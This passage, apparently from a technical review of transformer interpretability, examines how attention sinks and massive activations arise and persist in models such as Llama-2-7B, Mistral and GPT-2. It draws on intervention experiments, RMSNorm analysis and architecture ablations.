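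Li and colleagues' description makes more sense in terms of distance from the average output than variance across texts. Mixing pulls a later token's output towards the average, while the first token's output stays far from it. Variance across many texts cannot be the signal, because a neuron receives only one vector at a time. A BOS token that always comes first also has zero variance across texts, which is why Li and colleagues left it out of their variance measurement, yet it is the usual attention sink.

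*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that a sink token's value vector has a much smaller variance than other tokens' value vectors, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. The two results probably describe different stages. Before the amplifying layer, the first token is far from the average. After that layer, its massive activations dominate RMSNorm, so its normalised hidden state is nearly constant and its value vectors are small.

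### Moving the BOS token and changing the first key

The first token often differs from the others in three ways: it is a BOS token, it has the first rotary position, and it attends only to itself. Kiya and colleagues changed each of these separately, using 100 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens.

They first swapped the BOS token with the 16th token in the three models that use one. In Llama-2-7B, the sink score of the 16th position rose from almost zero to 76%, while the first position, now occupied by an ordinary token, still scored 92%. Llama-3.2-3B gave a similar result, with 43% at the 16th position and 89% at the first. The BOS token and the first position can therefore each produce a sink without the other.

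Mistral-7B v0.3 depends much more on the BOS token. After the swap, its first position fell from 98% to 17%, while the 16th rose to 64%. The relocated BOS token also began to attract attention before it developed massive activations, so something else must have caused that early attention.

A model can learn this kind of response to a particular token if the token regularly appears near the start during training. *Attention Needs to Focus* describes models trained with a fixed placeholder token at a chosen position. The placeholder became the sink when it was second, but the first token remained the sink when the placeholder was about 16 or more tokens from the start.

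For the rotary test, Kiya and colleagues removed the BOS token and gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. The sink score hardly changed in four of the five models they tested (from 93.1% to 92.7% in Llama-2-7B, for example), but in Mistral it rose from 3% to 15%.

This shows that later tokens do not use the rotation of the first token's key to identify it. It is weaker evidence about how the network marks the first token. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 however its key is rotated, and the intervention cannot change its attention output. Kiya and colleagues also left the queries unchanged, so they do not rule out every effect of RoPE.

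### Making a later token attend only to itself

The third test examines the causal mask directly. Kiya and colleagues forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, again without a BOS token. The table gives the sink scores before and after this change. The last two columns give the scores when they made the change only in the first three layers or only in the first layer.

| Model | First token, unchanged | 16th token, unchanged | 16th token, all layers changed | First three layers changed | First layer changed |
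|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 0.7% | 84% | 77% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92% | 0.1% | 74% | 67% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 3.4% | 3.7% | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen2-7B | 82% | 0% | 51% | 47% | 0.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 73% | 0% | 47% | 43% | 44% |

In four models, an ordinary token in the middle of a text became a strong sink and developed massive activations. The effect was much weaker in Mistral, but Mistral's first token is also a weak sink when there is no BOS token (3.4%), so the 15% at the 16th position is large by comparison. Mistral is therefore a poor test of this mechanism rather than a clear exception to it.

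The result also holds at positions other than the 16th. Llama-2-7B scored 85% when Kiya and colleagues changed the eighth token and 82% when they changed the 32nd. The type of text made more difference. At a length of 64 tokens, the score was 56% on mathematics problems and 64% on a general web collection. The artificial sink also shares attention with the original one. In Llama-2-7B, fewer than 1% of heads gave the 16th token more than half their attention on average, although 84% gave it more than 30%.

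Li and colleagues ran almost the same experiment on Llama-2-7B. They changed the attention mask so that the 11th token (index 10) could not attend to anything before it, while later tokens could attend as usual. The 11th token became a new sink. The same happened in Llama-3-8B.

These experiments are strong evidence that the lack of mixing helps cause the sink. But they cannot show which of the three descriptions is right, because forcing a token to attend only to itself at once prevents its value from mixing with others, moves its output away from the average, and makes every head copy the token's own value.

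### Telling the descriptions apart

Two of the descriptions come apart in the experiment in which Li and colleagues created a sink by enlarging the difference between an ordinary token's attention output and the average output. The token, again the 11th, attended normally, so its output was still a mixture. They changed that output to

$$o' = \mu + \lambda(o - \mu)$$

Here $o$ is the token's attention output before $W_O$, and $\mu$ is an average for that layer that they estimated from random tokens. The factor $\lambda$ controls how far the output moves. As they increased $\lambda$, the token received more attention.

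A short calculation shows why this worked when simply multiplying $o$ by $\lambda$ did not. The change can be rewritten as

$$o' = \lambda o - (\lambda - 1)\mu$$

so it is the same as the multiplication except that it also subtracts a large multiple of the average. For a token whose output is mostly average, multiplying $o$ alone strengthens what the token has in common with others. Subtracting the average leaves what is distinctive about it.

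A token can therefore become a sink even though its values are mixed, which counts against value-non-mixing as a strict requirement. But the change can be very large ($\lambda$ was 30 in the test on Llama-3-8B), and such a strong push may activate the sink neurons in a way that is rare on ordinary text. A useful additional control would be to move the output equally far from the average in a random direction. This would test whether distance alone creates a sink or whether the token's own value must supply the right direction.

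Li and colleagues also tested their account by training small models with 152 million parameters. In each head, they normalised the averaged values before applying $W_O$, so that they had a similar size at every position. The first token still attended only to itself, so its values remained unmixed, but the attention sink was much weaker. The largest coordinate of the first token's hidden state was on average 34 times the mean magnitude, compared with 83 times in the standard models. Validation loss improved slightly, from 2.78 to 2.74, across four training runs.

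This suggests that a lack of mixing does not lead to a strong sink when the outputs have similar sizes. It is weaker evidence about existing models, because a network trained with extra normalisation may learn to use its heads differently. The normalisation also changes the balance between heads that focus on a few tokens and heads that average over many.

The variance account is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain why nearly all first tokens activate the same neuron even though they lie far from the average in different directions. Some earlier step must turn these many directions into one. The MLP in layer 0 could do this, since it is non-linear and comes between the first two attention blocks. In Llama-2-7B, Yona and colleagues found that the gate weights of neuron 912 in this MLP perfectly separate first tokens from later ones. This shows that information about which token is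 first is available by layer 0's MLP, but researchers would need to ablate neuron 912 to find out whether the sink depends on it.

The most informative experiment not yet done would reverse Li and colleagues' amplification. Researchers could force the 16th token to attend only to itself, then shrink its output until it was no further from the average than an ordinary token's. The sink should survive if it depends on non-mixing and fade if it depends on distance. To test the account based on particular heads, they could force self-attention only in the head that Yona and colleagues associate with the token. If that head is mainly responsible for marking the token, the sink should still form, and forcing self-attention in the other heads instead should have little effect.

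Measuring coordinate 310 would make these tests more precise. Researchers could check how far each change moves this input to neurons 7890 and 10411, instead of checking only whether a sink appears many operations later. They should also measure the neurons' activations, since the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B suggests that other coordinates contribute.

For now, the descriptions make more sense as parts of one process than as competing explanations. The mask prevents the first token from mixing with others, which leaves its output far from the average, and in Llama-2-7B the heads' tendency to avoid the current token increases that distance. The amplification experiment and the trained models both suggest that distance from the average better describes what later components respond to than the lack of mixing does.

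### Whether the first attention layer is enough

Yona and colleagues attribute the marking to the first attention layer. Their evidence is that first and later tokens occupy separate regions immediately after it, with neuron 912 responding to the boundary. The last two columns of the table test whether this layer can mark a token without help. (Kiya and colleagues count layers from one, so the layer they call 1 is layer 0 here.)

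In Llama-2-7B, forcing the 16th token to attend to itself in layer 0 alone raised its sink score only from 0.7% to 2.4%, compared with 84% when the change was made in all layers. Changing layer 0 alone also had little effect in Qwen2-7B and produced only part of the full effect in Llama-3.2-3B. Changing the first three layers produced 90% to 93% of the full effect in all five models, while changing three layers in the middle or near the end had almost no effect.

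The order of the components in Llama-2-7B helps explain this. Its sink neurons are in the MLP of layer 1, so a token passes through two attention blocks before it reaches them. In the experiment on layer 0 alone, the 16th token mixed with other tokens again in layer 1, which probably diluted the mark. A real first token attends only to itself in both layers. The attention block in layer 2 comes too late to help create the massive activations, so layers 0 and 1 must together be mostly responsible for them. Changing only those two layers, and then layer 1 alone, would test this.

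The result is consistent with the observation that layer 0 separates first tokens from later ones. A signal that one neuron can detect can still be too weak, or too easily overwritten, to activate the sink neurons a layer later. But the result means that "the first layer marks the token" is an incomplete account of Llama-2-7B.

In Mistral and Pythia-1B, by contrast, changing the first layer alone had almost the full effect. Yona and colleagues report that Llama-2 was the only model they studied with the first-layer behaviour they describe, and their models included a version of Mistral. Changing the first attention layer is therefore enough in some models that may not have these heads, but not in Llama-2, which has them. The causal mask gives every model the same difference between first and later tokens, but each model seems to learn its own way of using it.

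### Full stops and line breaks

Some later tokens, such as the first full stop or line break in Llama-2-7B, become sinks without any intervention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that these delimiter tokens resemble the first token because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

The process starts with RMSNorm, which gives these tokens longer vectors than other tokens because their embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the vector of learned scale factors $g$. A longer normalised vector increases a token's attention to itself more than its attention to others. The token's score for itself is the product of its own query and key, which both grow with that length. Doubling the length quadruples a positive score for itself but only doubles its score for another token.

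In many heads, the delimiter attends mostly to itself, so its output is close to what it would be at the start of a text. The fixed map $M$ then moves this output towards the trigger direction, and the amplifying MLP enlarges it. Delimiters are therefore a natural version of the experiments that forced a token to attend to itself, although their values still mix a little with those of other tokens.

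This account does not explain why only the first full stop or line break becomes a sink in Llama-2-7B, since later ones have the same embedding and should also attend strongly to themselves. Kiya and colleagues leave open whether value-non-mixing can explain sinks that occur naturally in the middle of a text. Researchers could test whether self-attention causes these sinks by preventing a delimiter from attending to itself in the early layers. If it does, the delimiter's massive activations should disappear while those of the first token remain.

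## Tracing how the sink is maintained in later layers

After the amplifying layer creates massive activations at the first token, they last almost to the end of the network without any block renewing them. To maintain the attention sink, each later head must also produce queries that match that token's key. Most of the evidence suggests that a model creates the massive activations early and that its heads then use them in successive layers.

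### Why the massive activations persist

The hidden state after $n$ blocks is the starting vector plus everything those blocks wrote:

$$h^{(n)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the output of block $j$. For a massive activation of 2,600 in Llama-2-7B, the middle blocks typically write values between about 3 and 26 into the same coordinate.

Later blocks only add to the residual stream, but their additions could still shrink the value. In Llama-2-7B, 57 blocks lie between the MLP that creates the massive activations and the one that cancels them. If each added −26, together they would remove more than half of a value of 2,600. However, Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured a long plateau, so the additions must mostly be smaller than that or partly cancel out. Shi and colleagues found a similar plateau in the norm of Qwen3-4B's first token.

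A large norm also protects the token's direction, which is nearly all that later blocks receive after RMSNorm. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, derive how a small change $\delta$ affects the normalised vector, leaving out the learned scale factors:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(h+\delta) - \mathrm{Norm}(h) \approx \frac{\delta_\perp}{r(h)}, \qquad r(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_c h_c^2}$$

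Only $\delta_\perp$, the part of the change perpendicular to $h$, turns the token's direction, and its effect is divided by the norm of $h$. Peng and colleagues use this to argue that training updates barely turn the first token's direction, but the same formula applies to the vector a later block adds to the hidden state. Adding a perpendicular vector of norm 13 turns an ordinary hidden state of norm 13 by 45 degrees, but turns one of norm 2,600 by about 0.3 degrees.

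Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* that MLPs in the middle layers of several Qwen models and their relatives turn some later tokens into additional sinks. These secondary sinks last for between 2 and 22 layers, and they last longer when the MLP writes a vector with a larger norm. This would be expected if sinks persist passively, because writes from later layers take longer to outweigh a larger vector. The evidence is only a correlation, but rescaling one of these vectors and measuring how long the sink lasts would directly test whether size determines duration.

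### What RMSNorm does to the enlarged token

Attention heads take the normalised hidden state as input, and massive activations make up almost all of it. The table shows this for hidden states with four coordinates and scale factors of 1. Before normalisation, the enlarged and ordinary tokens differ only in their first coordinate.

| Token | Hidden state | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged token, text A | (1000, 2, −1, 3) | (2.00, 0.004, −0.002, 0.006) |
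| Enlarged token, text B | (1000, −3, 2, 1) | (2.00, −0.006, 0.004, 0.002) |
| Ordinary token, text A | (1, 2, −1, 3) | (0.52, 1.03, −0.52, 1.55) |
| Ordinary token, text B | (1, −3, 2, 1) | (0.52, −1.55, 1.03, 0.52) |

The two ordinary tokens point in different directions, with a cosine of −0.27. RMSNorm has turned the two enlarged tokens into nearly the same sparse vector, with one large coordinate and three close to zero. Their cosine is above 0.9999, so a head can hardly distinguish them.

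Li and colleagues measured this effect in layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, the first layer after the amplifying layer. After RMSNorm, coordinate 2533 of the first token had a magnitude of 1.257, about 263 times the average magnitude of 0.0048. Because there are more than 4,000 other coordinates, these figures imply that coordinate 2533 holds at most about 95% of the vector's squared length.

Real tokens converge in the same way as those in the table. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the directions of different tokens with massive activations in Llama-2-7B varied before the amplifying layer and were almost identical after it. Peng and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 texts without the BOS token, so that each text began with an ordinary token. They found that after two layers, the first token's direction was nearly the same in every text.

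The sink scores show the same change. Across all layers, removing the BOS token lowered Llama-3.1-8B's first-position score from 93.7% to 89.4%. From layer 2 onwards, the score was about 95.4% with or without the token. This also suggests layer 1 is the amplifying layer in this model, as Yona and colleagues found for Llama-3-8B.

RMSNorm also limits the effect of a massive activation. Before the learned scaling, no coordinate of a normalised vector can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 in Llama-2-7B. Once a value dominates the hidden state, making it larger changes very little. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, its largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, while the share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 34%.

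### How the fixed vector becomes a fixed key

A head computes the first token's key by multiplying its normalised hidden state by $W_K$. Only a few coordinates are large, so only a few columns of the matrix matter:

$$k_1 \approx \sum_{c \in C} x_{1,c}\, W_K^{(:,c)}$$

Here $C$ is the set of coordinates with massive activations, and $W_K^{(:,c)}$ is column $c$ of $W_K$. The large coordinates keep nearly the same proportions from text to text, and RoPE always gives the first token's key the same rotation, so the key hardly changes. A head in Llama-2-7B has 128 dimensions, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that the keys of sink tokens usually occupy only one or two.

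The same reasoning could explain why the sink's value vectors are so small. These vectors depend mainly on a few columns of $W_V$, so training could make those columns' contribution small without shrinking other tokens' values much.

With the key fixed, the score $q_i \cdot k_1$ depends only on the query. A head becomes a sink head if its queries reliably match the sink key better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens. In other heads, the queries match ordinary keys at least as well, so attention follows the content of the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues illustrate this with two-dimensional maps of one head of each kind. The queries lie closer to the sink key than to ordinary keys in the sink head, and about equally close to both in the other head. Such maps distort distances, so they are more useful as illustrations than as measurements.

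Their training experiments provide stronger evidence. They kept the total size of the attention block the same but divided it into different numbers of heads. The share of heads with a sink rose from 11% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions each to 46% with 32 heads of 128 dimensions and 52% with 16 heads of 256. Larger heads have more room to separate the sink key from ordinary keys, which would explain the increase.

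*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) provides similar evidence from models that process several kinds of media as well as text. Zeroing only the largest coordinate of the sink tokens' keys greatly reduced the attention those tokens received across the layers. The match between queries and the sink key therefore depends heavily on very few coordinates.

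### Telling sink heads from other heads

Li and colleagues used two measures to identify sink heads in layer 2 of Llama-2-7B:

$$\text{alignment} = \left|\cos(u_1, k_1)\right|, \qquad \text{positive share} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\!\left[q_i \cdot k_1 > 0\right]$$

The vector $u_1$, found with a singular value decomposition, is the direction in which the head's query matrix $W_Q$ produces its largest outputs. Alignment measures how close the sink key lies to that direction. The positive share is the proportion of tokens whose queries have a positive score with the sink key. It was close to 100% in heads with high alignment.

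Alignment ignores sign, so a head could have high alignment while its queries point directly away from the sink key. The positive share would reveal this. Even a positive share of 100% does not prove that a head has a sink, because softmax compares scores. If the sink scores 1 and one other token scores 3, the sink receives only about 12% of the weight. Confirming a sink therefore also requires measuring the head's attention, or the gap between the sink's score and those of other tokens. The alignment measure also leaves out RoPE, which rotates the queries before the head compares them with the key.

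A strong sink key does not guarantee that many heads will use it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model whose loss counted only positions from 1,024 to 4,096. Its largest activation was 38,470, ten times the usual size, but only 13% of its heads had a sink, compared with 46% in the standard model. However, they measured sinks in both models on 64-token texts, which contain none of the positions counted in the first model's loss.

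The same head can also behave differently on different texts. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) compared prompts with strong and weak sinks in Pythia-410M, a small open model, and found the difference concentrated in the middle and last layers. If the first token's key is nearly constant in those layers, most of the difference must come from the queries and the keys of competing tokens. This fits the behavior of the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, which shifts its attention away from the sink when there is something to copy.

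*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model may depend on the BOS token, its attention sink, even if it can do without some of the heads that attend to that token. The paper investigates whether those heads can be pruned to compress the model.

### The late blocks that cancel the massive activations

Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks write values about as large as the massive activations but with the opposite sign. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call these step-down blocks. In Llama-2-7B, the step-down block is the MLP of layer 30, the second-to-last layer. In Llama-3-8B, it is the MLP of the last layer, and in Llama-2-13B, both an MLP and an attention block contribute.

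Cancelling the massive activation makes the token's other coordinates readable again. In the four-coordinate example, adding −1,000 to the first coordinate of the enlarged token in text A leaves (0, 2, −1, 3), which RMSNorm turns into (0, 1.07, −0.53, 1.60). The three small values were in the residual stream all along, but the massive activation caused RMSNorm to shrink them almost to zero before each block read them.

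The late MLP that cancels the massive activations in Llama-2-7B works as a quadratic amplifier, like the early one that creates them. It can cancel them accurately on different texts because its input is nearly the same each time. But RMSNorm rescales that input, so it barely depends on the size of the activation. If an early layer wrote 5,200 instead of 2,600, the late MLP would still write about −2,600, leaving about 2,600 in place.

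Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the end of the network differently. In their models, the BOS token's norm levels off or falls, while the average norm of the other tokens rises sharply starting around 40–60% of the way through. The ratio of the BOS norm to that average drops from over 1,000 to below 10, mostly because the other tokens' norms grow.

That growth alone would not weaken the sink, because RMSNorm rescales each token separately, leaving the first token's key unchanged. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observe that many late heads switch from the sink to the current or previous token. Cancellation could cause this by changing the sink key, or the late heads could have queries that match nearby tokens better.

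### Created once or renewed in every layer

He and Liu (2025), in *Let That Sink In*, halved the attention that the sink token receives in every layer, and the sink disappeared. They conclude that each layer must add some of the sink token's value vector to the other tokens, so that later layers detect a connection between them and the sink.

The halving alone is too small to explain this result. A head that gave the sink 80% of its attention would still give it 40%, which is above the usual threshold of 30%. The intervention must also have changed the hidden states from which later layers compute attention.

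This could be upkeep of the sink, as He and Liu believe. That would be consistent with the massive activations persisting, because the first token's key could remain intact while the other tokens gradually lost whatever makes their queries match it. But the intervention also covers the layers that create the massive activations, so another explanation is at least as plausible.

If the other attention weights stay the same, halving the attention to the sink has the same effect on a head's output as halving the sink's value vector:

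$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}a_{i1}\right) v_1 = a_{i1}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}v_1\right)$$

After the amplifying layer, the sink's value vectors are already small, so the intervention should remove little there. In the first layers, these vectors are of ordinary size, and the first token's attention output consists entirely of its own value. If the intervention also halved the first token's attention to itself, it weakened the signal that marks the token as first, and the sink neurons might never have responded. This is a serious possibility because the experiments by Kiya and colleagues suggest that the first token's attention to itself, and the unmixed values that result, contribute to both the sink and the massive activations.

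Fesser and colleagues provide some evidence against the idea that the sink's value contributes something important. In a synthetic task where a head must sometimes add nothing, zeroing the sink's value had little effect, but redirecting the sink's attention to other tokens or giving the sink an ordinary value disrupted the output. However, they measured errors on the task, not whether a sink survived in later layers. Small updates could still add up over many heads and layers, and *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* proposes that sinks spread a shared direction through the network in this way.

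The best evidence that the sink is created early comes from an experiment by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who deleted what the MLP of layer 0 adds to the BOS token in Llama-3-8B. The token's norm stayed within about twice that of other tokens, and the later layers did not rebuild the sink. No heads had a sink at any depth, compared with the usual 85–100%. Yona and colleagues found the sink neurons in layer 1, so the deletion may have removed the input that activates them. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, the massive activations build up in several stages, so the sink is not always created in a single step.

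This experiment shows that later layers need the early write, but not that the write is enough to maintain the sink. Shi and colleagues intervened only in the layers after Qwen3-4B's amplifying layer. In each of these layers, they zeroed the coordinates of the first token's attention input that had the largest RMSNorm scale factors, but did not edit the residual stream. The sink weakened but did not disappear.

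Zeroing the whole input lowered a fine-tuned model's average score on five benchmarks from 64.4 to 37.9. A zero input produces a zero key, which cannot attract attention from any query. The later layers therefore need to read the enlarged token, even though they do not have to enlarge it again. A model fine-tuned with the whole input zeroed averaged 62.2, so this need comes partly from training.

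Changes to the other tokens can affect the sink too. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) edited the hidden states of a whole text after a layer computed attention. They changed how strongly the tokens varied along their main shared directions, without changing those directions or the average token. In Qwen2.5, this lowered the next layer's attention to the first token by about 0.02 compared with the opposite edit. The match between queries and the first token's key changed in the same direction as attention in 97.7% of cases. The effect is small, but it confirms that the sink depends on more than one early write.

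Their observations of Qwen3 also show that a sink can form before the massive activation appears, so some heads can evidently identify the first token without it. They counted a sink as formed once at least half of a layer's heads gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. The sink formed at layer 7 for 40 prompts and at layer 3 for 10 others, although the massive activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups.

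A more selective version of He and Liu's experiment would help show how much later layers must do to maintain the sink. Researchers could halve attention to the sink only after the amplifying layer, leave the first token's attention to itself unchanged, and record each head's attention to the sink before halving it. If later layers must maintain the sink, the recorded values should fall from layer to layer while the first token's massive activations remain.

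## Checking whether another model uses the same circuit

Two models can have equally strong attention sinks but produce them through different circuits. In Llama-2-7B, the causal mask distinguishes the first token, an early MLP enlarges that token's hidden state, and later heads produce queries that match its key. GPT-2, the best-studied alternative, has no RoPE, but it has a learned vector for each position and a learned constant in every query, both of which Llama-2 lacks.

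### How GPT-2 favours the first position

GPT-2 adds a position vector $p_j$ to the embedding of the token at position $j$ before the first layer. Its heads also add learned constants, called biases, to the queries and keys:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j + b_K$$

Multiplying these out splits the attention score into four terms:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \underbrace{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}_{\text{content match}} + \underbrace{(W_Q x_i)\cdot b_K}_{\text{query only}} + \underbrace{b_Q \cdot (W_K x_j)}_{\text{key only}} + \underbrace{b_Q\cdot b_K}_{\text{constant}}$$

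The query-only term and the constant are the same for every token that token $i$ can attend to, so the softmax cancels them. The key-only term varies between the tokens receiving attention but is the same for every query. It can therefore draw attention to one token from tokens throughout the text.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* shows that the key-only term favours the first position. The paper measures this term in layers 3 to 10, counting from zero, of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. The term's values for the first token are clearly separated from those for later tokens. Differences in score can have a large effect on attention. For example, if one token scores 4 higher than 39 equally scored tokens after the usual scaling, it receives 58% of the attention.

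Rewriting the key-only term shows where the advantage comes from:

$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (W_K x_j) = \sum_c u_c\, x_{j,c}, \qquad u = W_K^\top b_Q$$

The term is large when a token has large values in the coordinates where $u$ is also large, with matching signs. The first position vector produces such values once the MLP of layer 0 has transformed it. The paper calls the result the effective positional encoding:

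$$\mathrm{EPE}_j = p_j + \mathrm{MLP}_0(p_j)$$

For the first position, this vector has extreme values in coordinates 138, 378 and 447, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. $u$ also tends to be largest in these coordinates. The key the vector produces points in roughly the same direction as the query bias, while the keys for other positions tend to point away from it. The bias therefore raises the first token's score and lowers the others.

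Treating the position signal separately from the token is an approximation, because the MLP is non-linear and receives the sum of the two. The paper's check was to compare the MLP's output with and without the position vector. The median cosine similarity between this difference and the effective encoding was above 0.82 at every position, and above 0.99 at the first. When the comparison included the layer's attention and normalisation, the median at the first position was 0.76, so the approximation is good but not exact.

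### Changing one part of GPT-2 at a time

The paper tested this explanation on 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, divided equally between ordinary language, maths problems and code. It measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each input to the first token. The table shows the results for the unmodified model and for nine changes to it.

| Change | Attention to the first token | Share of normal |
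|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 | 45% |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 | 3% |
| Swap the effective encodings of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6% |
| Swap the raw position directions instead | 0.557 | 99% |
| Zero the first token's embedding | 0.561 | almost 100% |
| Skip every MLP | 0.283 | 50% |
| Remove every position vector | 0.099 | 18% |
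| Zero the key-matrix columns for coordinates 138, 378 and 447 | 0.367 | 65% |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 | 100% |

Perfectly even attention would give the first token an average of 0.034. Replacing the first position vector reduces the attention the token receives to about half of that, so the sink is gone. Zeroing the token's embedding has almost no effect. In GPT-2, then, the sink depends on the position vector, not the word in first position.

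The two swaps test whether the MLP has to transform the position vector first. At position 1, each swap takes the part of the layer 0 MLP's output that lies along the first position's direction and replaces it with an equal amount along the second position's direction. It does the reverse at position 2. Attention collapses when the swap uses the directions of the effective encodings, but barely changes when it uses those of the raw position vectors. However, the size of the change depends on how much of the MLP's output lies along each direction, so if the output contains little of the raw vectors, swapping their directions changes very little and is a weak control.

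The query bias and the three coordinates have smaller effects. Without the bias, the first token still receives about seven times the attention it would get under an even split. The paper's table describes each component as necessary, which is too strong if it means that no sink can form without it. The paper acknowledges that other components must also contribute. The result of skipping every MLP is the hardest to interpret, because doing so disrupts the whole network as well as the position signal.

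### What GPT-2 and Llama have in common

GPT-2 and Llama-2 differ most in how they mark the first token. GPT-2 receives the mark at the input, while Llama-2 has to create it through the causal mask. The later steps are more similar. In both models, an early MLP writes extreme values into a few coordinates, and the key matrix turns them into a key that many queries match.

The query bias also has a close counterpart in models without one. Any head's queries can be written as an average query $\bar q$ plus a remainder $r_i$:

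$$q_i \cdot k_1 = \bar q \cdot k_1 + r_i \cdot k_1$$

The first part favours the first token equally for every query, just as the key-only term does. In GPT-2, some of the average query comes from a bias. Llama-2 has no such bias, so it has to compute the whole average query from the hidden states, and RoPE then rotates it. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* suggests that a feature shared by all hidden states could replace the missing bias, but does not test this in other models.

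The paper concludes that different architectures produce sinks through different circuits, since sinks also appear in models without query biases, without MLPs or without position encodings. This is convincing as a claim about particular weights, but the circuits could still perform similar calculations with different parts, as the average-query comparison suggests.

### Which parts a sink requires

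Changing a trained model shows what that model depends on, but to find out whether a sink can form without a component, researchers have to train a model without it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models of 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink score | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
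| Extra RMSNorm after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Older non-linear MLP (GeLU) | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| One linear layer as the MLP | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention blocks instead of MLPs | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| 32 heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

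The three normalisation changes remove most of the massive activation but leave a strong sink. An extra RMSNorm limits how much any block can write to the residual stream. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately into a bounded range, so one huge coordinate cannot push the others towards zero and turn the first token into a nearly fixed vector in the usual way. The sink score nevertheless rises to 61%. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the first token was still the sink in this model, but did not identify the circuit responsible.

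Attention sinks can therefore form without massive activations, even though Llama-2-7B fails when researchers zero those activations. Llama-2-7B depends on them because its weights developed around them, but a model trained under other constraints can develop weights that use something else. None of the normalisation changes raised perplexity, so the alternative seems to work equally well.

The type of MLP matters even less for whether a sink forms. GPT-2's MLP has the older GeLU design, in which each neuron has one set of input weights. It therefore lacks the product of gate and up weights that makes neuron 7890 so powerful in Llama-2-7B. The 7-billion-parameter model with GeLU still had a sink score of 69.3% and a largest activation close to the standard model's. Even the model with no MLPs had a sink. A search for one dominant neuron could therefore fail in a model with an ordinary sink.

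Gu and colleagues did a similar experiment with position encodings, using Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, excluding embeddings. The sink score was 33% with learned position vectors, 18% with RoPE and 20% with no position encoding. When they moved the normalisation from before each block to after it, the sink score was still 13.5%. In that design, massive activations appeared just before the normalisation, which then removed them, so recording hidden states only after each layer would miss them.

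Head size comes closest to being a requirement for sinks. Sinks almost disappeared when Sun, Canziani and colleagues reduced each head from 128 dimensions to 8. But this also cut the attention block's total size to a sixteenth and made the model worse at predicting text. With the total size kept constant, a model with 8-dimensional heads still had a sink score of 11%.

Two of their other models separate the effects more clearly, because they have the same total of 1,024 attention dimensions. The sink score was 37.1% with 8 heads of 128 dimensions and 27.9% with 32 heads of 32. Larger heads do favour sinks, but between these sizes the effect is moderate. The steep drop comes with heads much smaller than those in most current models. (GPT-2's heads have 64 dimensions.)

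Training also affects these figures. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues doubled the training data for the standard design, the sink score rose from 46.0% to 63.3%, while the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848. With a quarter of the usual learning rate, the score was 18.6%. They give one figure per design and don't report how much results vary between repeated training runs. The gap between 46.0% and 44.7% is therefore too small to interpret, and even large differences between two published models may come from their training rather than their architecture.

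### Where RoPE models get absolute position

RoPE tells a head only how far apart two tokens are, but heads in RoPE models also respond to absolute position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured this in models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each head, they predicted the attention scores from the distance between two tokens, then added the tokens' absolute positions and recorded the improvement:

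$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{distance and position}} - R^2_{\text{distance}}$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the scores that a prediction explains. It improved by less than 0.02 on average in all three models, but by 0.25 to 0.31 for queries from the first five tokens. Absolute position therefore matters mostly near the start of a text.

They then removed the causal mask without retraining the models. They attribute the lost part of the improvement to the mask and the remaining part to position information in the residual stream. The table gives the remaining share, calculated in three ways.

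| Model | All positions | First five tokens | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 39% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 9% | 20% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 12% | 51% | 66% |

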